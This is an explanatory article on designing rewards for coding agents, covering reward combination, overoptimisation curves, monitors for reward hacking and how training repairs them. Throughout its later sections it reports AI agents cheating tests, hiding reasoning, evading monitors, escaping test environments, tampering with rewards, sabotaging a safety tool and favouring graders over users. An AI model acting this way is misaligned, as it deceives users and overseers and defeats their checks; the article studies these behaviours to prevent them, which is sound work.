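The users were simulated. A language model rewrote detailed requests as vague ones, which cut the average software issue from 194 words to 11. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, played the user and could see the original request. A question counted as low effort if the answer was in the original request, medium effort if the user could only say "I don't know", and high effort if the user would have to do some work, such as reading the code. Each user had one of 20 preferences, such as answering only multiple-choice questions or answering none. The team used 12 preferences in training and kept eight for testing, including one for a joke in every question.

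Before comparing attempts, the team clipped each total to between 0 and 1.

| Attempt, with the user's preference kept | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, easy questions only | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Solved, one medium-effort question | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Solved, one high-effort question | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Solved, two high-effort questions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failed, easy questions only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
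| Failed, one high-effort question | −0.45 | 0 |
| Failed, three high-effort questions | −1.45 | 0 |

An agent that fails a task can earn at most 0.10 for good manners, so politeness alone earns little reward. However, solving the task doesn't always take priority, because two burdensome questions lower the score of a solved task below that of a polite failure. Clipping also removes some incentives, since bonuses add nothing to a perfect score and further burdensome questions don't lower the score of a failing attempt that has already reached zero.

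The team trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions responsible for a software bug and to research questions on the web. The table shows the scores on the software task when the requests were vague.

| Rewards used in training | Task | Proactivity | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and proactivity | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
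| Task and personalisation | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on task success alone cut personalisation by 11.6 points here and by 16.6 in web research. It changed proactivity only slightly, by −1.3 and +2.0 points. With the two interaction rewards added, the task score stayed within a point of task-only training, and the average of all six scores rose from 45.3 to 62.0. The two interaction rewards compete with each other, since leaving out either one raised the score for the other. The personalisation scores are harder to compare because they count only sessions in which the agent asked something, and the agents asked at different rates.

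The small bonuses seem to have helped despite the clipping. In a preliminary test without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and about half of them were good. Penalties alone reduced the number to 0.81. Adding the bonuses raised it to 1.10, and 93% of those questions were good.

On full bug repair, which the agent hadn't trained on, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% with vague requests but fell from 55.8% to about 53% with the original precise ones. The drop could easily be chance, but some loss is plausible when a precise request leaves nothing to ask about.

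The gains partly carried over to real users. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 programmers for 300 sessions, and the programmers gave the trained agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent solved 71% of the tasks and the starting model solved 70%, so the higher rating probably came from better interaction. Users said the number of questions was about right in 79% of sessions. But the agent asked more high-effort questions than the other two, and some users complained that its questions were generic or that it got stuck in a loop when they couldn't supply a detail. The programmers could see the full problem description and the correct fix, so they were better able to answer than most people who report a bug.

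### Adding first or normalising first

Sun and colleagues used a common form of group training called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which divides each attempt's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the attempt's total reward and $A_j$ is its *advantage*, the size and direction of the push it gets from training.

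Take a group of two attempts whose totals differ by $g$. Each lies $g/2$ from the mean, and the standard deviation is also $g/2$, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever $g$ is. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out what this does to combined rewards. An attempt that wins on one reward gets the same push as an attempt that wins on two. (They print ±0.71 because they use the other common formula for the standard deviation.)

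Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales across the whole training batch. Before that rescaling, the two methods compare as follows.

| Worse attempt's rewards | Better attempt's rewards | Add first | Normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to describe images, proves a similar result for graded scores. If the other attempts are held fixed, adding the rewards first gives an attempt the same advantage for any mix of rewards with the same total.

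Normalising each reward before adding them doesn't recover every difference between attempts. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two of three attempts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so all the totals are equal. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights, although Liu and colleagues say their method would still tell these attempts apart.

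The method also loses some information that adding first keeps. Suppose one attempt fixes the bug and scores 1 for correctness and 0.50 for style, while another fails and scores 0 and 0.51. Adding first favours the repair, by 1.50 to 0.51. Normalising first gives the repair +1 for correctness and −1 for style, and the failed attempt the reverse, so both total zero and the 0.01 difference in style cancels the difference in correctness. Larger groups make exact cancellation unlikely, but any reward that barely varies within a group still gains influence that the designer did not intend.

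Normalising rewards before adding them has helped in practice, by varying amounts. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to call tools, this method raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%, averaged over five runs. On four sets of coding problems, with one reward for passing tests and one for brevity, it raised pass rates by 1.1 to 3.3 points. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that a model trained this way held its peak accuracy, while adding the rewards first made accuracy peak early and then decline gradually.

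*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from GDPO. With seven coding rewards combined, GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three of four model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. The paper's own method keeps the plain sum of the rewards and divides it by a number based on how strongly they correlate. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Each team found its own method best, which is common in this field and a reason to discount the size of the gains.

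The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor's team doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the division inflates small differences when every attempt in a group is equally correct. With the clipped rewards above, if seven attempts score 1.00 and one scores 0.95 because of a single medium-effort question, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of −2.6, the same as if it had failed completely and scored 0.

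Liu and colleagues also ran their tool-calling experiment without the division, and the model never learned the required format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness dominated the sum. Without the division, the designer has to choose the scale of each reward carefully.

### When the easy reward wins

Lowering a reward's weight doesn't always lower its priority. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier to learn than answering correctly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over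 the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

They then tried a gate that rewarded brevity only when the answer was right. The table shows the larger model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest.

| Length reward | Combination | Right answers | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | Add first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
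| For any short answer | Normalise first | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for short, right answers | Add first | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for short, right answers | Normalise first | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy by 3.1 and 4.6 points, and normalising first raised it by 2.9 and 4.4, so the two changes helped about equally. The trained model did better than the starting model only when both were used. The gate made outputs somewhat longer, a trade-off that suits a designer who puts correct answers first. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects with the gate in place. *SAW* (2026) instead changes the weights during training, because one reward can stop improving long before another.

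A fixed limit treats a typing error and a week's project alike. Composer 2's length penalty has a curve that avoids this:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1 - q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the text, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the penalty curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, raising $x$ from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, and so does raising it from 8 to 15. The penalty for wasted effort is therefore larger on a quick task, where a user is more likely to notice it. Cursor's team says the agent learned efficient habits from this penalty, such as making several tool calls at once.

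The team combines this penalty with its rewards for coding style and communication, and adds more terms when it sees a bad habit. At one stage the agent was leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it was using none of its tools except the terminal. Adding terms during training lets the designer respond to what the agent does, but each new term changes the balance among the existing ones.

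### Pairing tests with human examples

Some qualities are hard to write down as a reward, but people's work contains many examples of them. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One fixed bugs, and the other, called a discriminator, learned to tell the first model's fixes from fixes written by people. The reward for a fix was $T \times D$, where $T$ is 1 if the tests pass and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that a person wrote it.

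The model fixed 65% of 500 Python bugs, up from 50%, and its edits stayed about as small as human ones. A model trained on the tests alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs, even though it was prompted not to. Those rewrites resemble Result C, and the combined reward discouraged them without anyone setting a limit on the size of a change.

Multiplying the two rewards mattered most when the tests were flawed. In one arithmetic task, the model could pass by editing the test file, and a tenth of the examples it learned from, which came from another AI model, o4-mini, showed cheating. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, the discriminator gives cheating 0 and honest work 0.5, and honest work passes with probability $p$. If the rewards are added, cheating earns 1 and honest work earns $p + 0.5$ on average, so cheating earns more whenever $p$ is below 50%. If they are multiplied,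 cheating earns 0 and honest work earns $0.5p$ on average, so honest work earns more whenever $p$ is above 0. With multiplication, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Models that first learned from the same examples and then trained on the flawed tests cheated in over 96% of cases. On ordinary bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

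Damani and colleagues describe the product as putting correctness first. This holds for any single attempt, but a policy that is correct less often can still earn a higher average reward. A policy that passes 60% of the time with a $D$ of 0.5 averages 0.30, while one that passes 90% of the time with a $D$ of 0.3 averages 0.27.

The designer also has to choose what the discriminator sees. When the team applied the method to short stories and showed the discriminator the full text, it relied heavily on length and training became unstable. Summaries of plot, style and tone worked better. Resemblance to human work is also a proxy for quality. METR's maintainers rejected some human-written changes too, and an unusually good repair might lose reward because it looks unlike anything a person would write.

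### Reasoning and obedience to the user's constraints

Users often add constraints, such as "answer in Chinese" or "change only this file". A reward for right answers does not cover these constraints unless the designer adds a term for them. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added between one and three checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 reasoning models obeyed all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, and no model it evaluated did so in more than a quarter of cases.

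Fu and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Xu reproduces the results.

| Model | Right answers | All constraints obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.2% → 14.6% | 10.0% → 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6% → 28.4% | 16.0% → 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.9% → 24.9% | 9.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 32.6% | 9.8% → 7.9% |

Obedience fell in all four models, by 2, 23, 4 and 8 problems out of 420, so only the second drop is large. The models rarely obeyed to begin with, so obedience had little room to fall. The evidence supports a real but modest effect in small models from 2025.

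Xu attributes the effect to a tie. If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer receives 1 whether or not it respects the word limit, so the reward provides no incentive to keep following the limit. Xu proposes breaking the tie with a small extra reward. By the supporting theorem, when two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make the preferred one strictly better.

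The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but in training the size of the bonus matters. Suppose obeying the constraint earns an extra 0.01. In a group of four right answers where two obey, the totals are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. If two answers are right and two are wrong, and one of each pair obeys, the advantages are about 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01, so obeying barely changes an answer's advantage. This division, which Cursor's team avoids, therefore makes a tiny bonus work almost like a strict order of priority, with correctness first and obedience second. That is useful when a program checks the constraint, but risky when the bonus comes from a noisy judge, because the division also magnifies the judge's errors.

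Xu's main practical example is a published method for controlling how long a model reasons. Its reward is 1 for a right answer minus 0.0003 for each token above or below a target length. The trained model kept close to its targets and beat a comparison model that had a hard limit. But missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and beyond 3,333 tokens the penalty exceeds the reward for a right answer, so this is a weighted sum with a substantial weight on length. The result shows that a model can learn to reason well and meet a length target together, but not whether a tiny bonus would be enough.

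Rewarding only constraint satisfaction causes the opposite problem. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that published models trained only on constraint checks satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Even frontier models could get full marks for responses with almost no content. In models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, adding a bonus based on the response's likelihood kept quality near or above its starting level, and the models still satisfied more constraints than before.

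A designer who wants both can gate some constraints on success but not others. A word limit is a good candidate for a gate, since a wrong answer of the right length is of little use. The penalty for breaking a rule like "Don't touch the customer database" should apply to every attempt, because breaking it does harm whether or not the agent fixes the dates.

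## Noticing when the agent exploits the reward, and repairing it

A reward function that works at the start of a training run may fail by the end, because the agent keeps changing while the function stays the same. Typically, the proxy reward and performance on the goal rise together at first. Performance on the goal then levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the reward sees what looks like steady progress.

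### The curve and its formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve in language models that wrote single answers. Having people judge every version would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and checked them with the gold model.

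They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the same text. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gold score roughly follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants differ between the methods, but in both, $\alpha$ reflects how fast answers improve at first and $\beta$ reflects how fast exploitation cancels the improvement. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

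Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$.

| Distance $d$ | Answers sampled per question | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Sampling 147 answers works better than sampling six, but sampling 22,000 loses that gain. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and falls back to zero at about 7.4.

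Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. They also show that ordinary random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because if the proxy were the gold score plus normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. A fall requires either noise with unusually extreme values or another kind of error, such as a feature that the proxy consistently overrates. This agrees with the evidence from faulty tests, where errors that the agent could reliably trigger did the most harm.

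In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had drifted, and a stronger penalty only made it stop drifting sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that, like Span-KTO, learn directly from people's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the fall.

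### When to stop training

If performance on the goal rises before it falls, the designer could stop training at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when stopping is safe. They tested pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

The paper explains this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Together, all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the shape, then along that side. As it moves along the side, the policy still gains proxy reward but may move away from the goal.

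Suppose the designer knows that the true direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's, and the policy is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. In the worst case, the policy is moving at $\varphi + \theta$ to the true direction, and it loses true reward once that exceeds 90°. This happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ is the rate of proxy gain as a share of the fastest possible rate, the rule is to stop when

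$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{fastest possible rate}$$

If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half the fastest possible rate per unit of change in behaviour.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But because it is designed for the worst case, it often stopped training while the true reward was still rising, and the average loss was between 10% and 44% depending on the environment. It also gives no protection if the designer's estimate of $\theta$ is too low. Nobody can calculate these angles exactly for a coding agent, because it has too many possible states. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. A designer with such a measure can also use it more simply, by scoring saved versions of the agent at intervals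 and keeping the best one.

### Measures to keep out of training

Any measure used for this has to stay out of the reward. The table lists some that would suit the date export agent.

| Measure | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests with new dates | The agent passes the training tests more often, but not these |
| Expert review of a random sample of passes | The share of real repairs falls |
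| Counts of files changed, questions and edits | A sudden change that nobody intended |
| Tasks with an obvious loophole | The agent starts using it |
| Tasks with no honest solution | The agent reports success |

The fourth row is a "canary", which EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes testing as an early warning. The last row matters because an agent may start exploiting the reward only when it gets stuck. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark in which models that behaved well on standard tasks exploited the reward on harder versions.

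No single measure is enough. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat and compared ways of detecting the cheating against human review. A model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests with new dates would still catch Result A, but they wouldn't reveal that an agent had copied a correct fix.

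A public benchmark may also have the same loopholes as the reward. Rogero recounts that in June 2026 Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution. A rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that an agent is getting better at repairing code.

The agent's written reasoning is also useful evidence, because models sometimes state that they are about to cheat. But Rogero reports that penalising a model for such statements can teach it to hide its reasoning and continue cheating. Designers therefore have good reason to read the reasoning but leave it out of the reward. Leaving it out takes some care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that some of the company's training runs had accidentally used the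 reasoning because of faults in the training software.

### The Qwen Team's monitor

The Qwen Team first removed obvious leaks from its training environments, for instance by disabling network access on tasks that didn't need it. It then built a monitor that reads whole trajectories and feeds into the reward. *The Verification Horizon* examined seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. For five of them, attempts showing the behaviour passed less often than the 60% average. The two exceptions both involved seeking out existing solutions. One appeared in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed. That makes it more worrying for training, which reinforces whatever passes most often.

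*The Verification Horizon* describes the monitor as a repeating process:

1. Software records the agent's commands, network use, file access and final code.
2. The monitor compares this record with a list of high-risk patterns and lowers the reward for the parts of the attempt that match.
3. After each period of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed or triggered the monitor.
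4. The team adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

The table compares an agent trained without the monitor to one trained with it. A clean pass is one that doesn't trigger the monitor, and the last column gives the total of clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
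| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| **Average** | **40.22% → 60.53%** | **28.57% → 0.56%** | **68.79% → 61.09%** |

A designer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have preferred the unmonitored agent. That agent's clean passes also followed the familiar curve, dropping sharply late in training while its overall pass rate could still rise.

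The improvement in clean passes is harder to interpret, because the monitor that defines "clean" also shaped the agent's reward. An agent can avoid triggering the monitor by working honestly or by finding shortcuts that aren't on its list. For none of the gain to be real, at least a third of the monitored agent's clean passes would have to rely on such shortcuts. That seems unlikely, because the team kept looking for new ones. The fall in total passes is also mildly reassuring, since an agent that had switched to undetected shortcuts would have been less likely to lose passes.

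Nor do the figures show that the agent became better at honest repairs. Among attempts that didn't trigger the monitor, about 65% passed without monitoring and 61% with it. The increase in clean passes came from having many more unflagged attempts. (This comparison is rough, because the unmonitored agent may have used shortcuts mainly on the hardest tasks, leaving easier ones in the unflagged group.)

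For an independent check, people who had no part in building the monitor would first read a random sample of clean passes and apply their own definition of honest work. If a third of the passes hid shortcuts, a sample of 30 would contain about ten. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, the reviewers would have to read about 300 passes and find no shortcuts, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. The designer should mix in some known cheats to find out how many the reviewers miss. Testing both agents on new private tasks, in a sealed environment with no existing solution available, would also help. If the monitored agent solved more of them, the gain would not depend on anyone's definition of "clean".

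### Choosing a repair

When a designer finds an exploit, there are four main ways to repair the training setup.

| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Close the loophole | The fault is specific and cheap to fix | The agent finds another one |
| Correct the score, so that a detected exploit counts as a failure | The loophole has to stay open, and detection is reliable | Exploits still pay if detection is weak |
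| Penalise the conduct, so that it scores below a failure | The conduct is harmful whether or not it succeeds | The agent learns to avoid detection |
| Change the task | The task is broken, or invites the exploit by its nature | Useful training material is lost |

The choice between correcting and penalising depends on how well the designer can detect the exploit. Suppose an exploit always passes the tests, the monitor catches it with probability $c$, and a caught exploit scores $-k$. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If the monitor never flags honest work, the exploit earns less than honesty when

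$$c > \frac{1 - p}{1 + k}$$

On a hard task where $p$ is 10%, scoring caught exploits at zero deters them only if the monitor catches more than 90% of them. A penalty of 1 lowers this threshold to 45%, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 18%.

Large penalties therefore look attractive when the monitor is weak, but they make its mistakes more harmful. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, a penalty of 4 lowers the average reward for honest work on this task to about −0.1, so the agent would do better not to try. A large penalty also gives the agent more to gain from evading the monitor. Cutting the chance of detection by ten percentage points raises its average reward by 0.1 with no penalty and by 0.5 with a penalty of 4. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments in 2026, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. Discarding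 flagged attempts is not neutral either, as Cursor learned from Composer's broken tool calls.

Cursor's next model illustrates the choice. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. As the model improved, it sometimes recovered information about the deleted code from traces left in the environment. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents but doesn't say how it repaired them. If there are few kinds of traces, removing them would be the natural repair. If new kinds kept appearing, it might be better to ask for features that had never existed, which would leave nothing to recover but would require someone to write new tests.

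Changing the final reward is an imprecise way to correct small, local mistakes. One call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the score of an attempt with hundreds of valid calls. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and looks at how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to reproduce that change without the hint. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication.

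Asking the model not to exploit the reward is much less dependable. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test in which METR varied the instructions on a task where a model exploited the reward in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. Asking the model to use methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%, and the best instructions lowered it only to 70%. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests small samples, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

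Fixing the reward doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. In February 2026, Anthropic saw its Mythos Preview model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a version from before the habits appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing. A habit can also pass from one model to the next. Rogero recounts how an OpenAI reward for a "nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI used some of those answers to train later models, which then mentioned goblins excessively too.

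By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was making environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and readmitted them only after repairing them. Automated monitors had caught some of the faults earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. That summer, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and Anthropic halted its higher-risk environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

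### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

An agent that exploits its reward can cause damage beyond its task. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

In 2025, Anthropic found a possible link between cheating and wider misconduct. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things they hadn't trained it to do. It deceived users about its goals and cooperated with imagined criminals. When asked to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in conversation, but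 not in programming tasks.

Telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the reward greatly reduced the other misconduct, while strict warnings against exploiting it made the misconduct worse. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission doesn't learn to associate high reward with breaking rules. Anthropic uses permissive prompts as a backstop for exploits it fails to detect. These prompts don't repair the reward, since the model still learns to cheat. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it.

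*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit rewards without developing the severe misconduct that Anthropic saw in its 2025 model. One difference is that Anthropic's model was first trained on material about the exploits, whereas these models learned them only through reinforcement.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up that was closer to ordinary training. It trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The public models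 are a useful comparison because they too had a great deal of reinforcement learning, in environments that Anthropic had tried to repair. But another language model simulated the results of every action, so the findings may not carry over exactly to real systems.

The misconduct was also narrower than in 2025. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on the study, the model still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and complied only when the prompt said that a grader would score the answer. If this holds for other models, exploited rewards do less damage to everyday conversations than the 2025 result suggested. This narrowness also makes the damage easy to miss. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the model looked largely normal on broad safety tests.

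A model that behaves badly only when it expects a score may have learned to pursue the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They taught OpenAI's o3 model that users wanted one thing and the grader preferred another, then checked which it followed. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training progressed. A designer could run the same test on successive versions of an agent.

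Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, but it doesn't consider them the only cause. Anthropic had no warning of misconduct that severe from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests specifically for such misconduct, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

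### How often current agents cheat

The best current agents seldom cheat when they have the chance, while others cheat more than half the time. The security startup Gray Swan publishes a tracker of cheating rates for 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

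These differences are far too large to dismiss as noise. They show that a very capable agent doesn't have to cheat often, but not that cheating falls as models improve. Rogero describes two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which more capable models cheated less. The tracker also can't show which training methods produced the low rates, because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

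Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and the next most honest model 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent cheats in ordinary work, since both use situations that researchers chose to reveal cheating. For real use, Rogero cites an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, which found severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work in nearly 2% of coding sessions.

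Gray Swan argues that even low rates matter because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities a day and took 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on 55% of days. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%, so a designer checking whether a repair worked needs the rate for each scenario as well as the average.

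## Whether one number can stand for all three demands

Designers keep repairing rewards because agents keep finding faults in them. A better number might end the repairs, or it may be that no single number can be verifiable, faithful to the goal and good for the user's experience at once. The search for such a number could fail in three ways: the number might not exist, it might exist but nobody can write it down, or someone might write down a good approximation that stops working once training optimizes it heavily.

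### What a goal must be like for a reward to express it

Computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (full records of what happened) and between gambles over histories. A reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions. The right-hand column gives examples for a coding agent.

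| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal | No view on whether a clearer summary is worth a longer wait |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | B over C for size, C over D for speed, D over B for clarity |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two others doesn't reverse their order | A limit on the average number of questions |
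| Continuity | If one option is best and another worst, some gamble between them is exactly as good as any option in the middle | Never risk the user's data, whatever the benefit |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories only scales the gap between them, by a factor from 0 to 1 | Any naming style, as long as every file uses the same one |

The first four are the classical conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that some number $u$ ranks every history and every gamble correctly. Bowling and colleagues add the fifth, which makes it possible to build $u$ from rewards for single steps. If $t$ is a step and $h$ is the history after it, then

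$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $r(t)$ depends only on the current step, so it is called a *Markov* reward. Without the fifth condition a reward still exists, but calculating it may require the full history up to that step.

A reasonable goal can violate independence if it includes a limit on questions. Suppose the designer wants the agent to solve as many tasks as possible while asking at most 0.5 questions per task on average. Agent P solves 60% of tasks and asks 0.4 questions per task. Agent Q solves 80% but asks 0.8, so the designer prefers P. Then let a silent agent, which solves 50% and asks nothing, handle half the tasks in each case. The mixture with P solves 55% and asks 0.2 questions per task, while the mixture with Q solves 65% and asks 0.4. Both are within the limit, so the designer prefers the mixture with Q. No single score can reproduce this reversal, because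 the silent agent adds the same amount to both mixtures' average scores.

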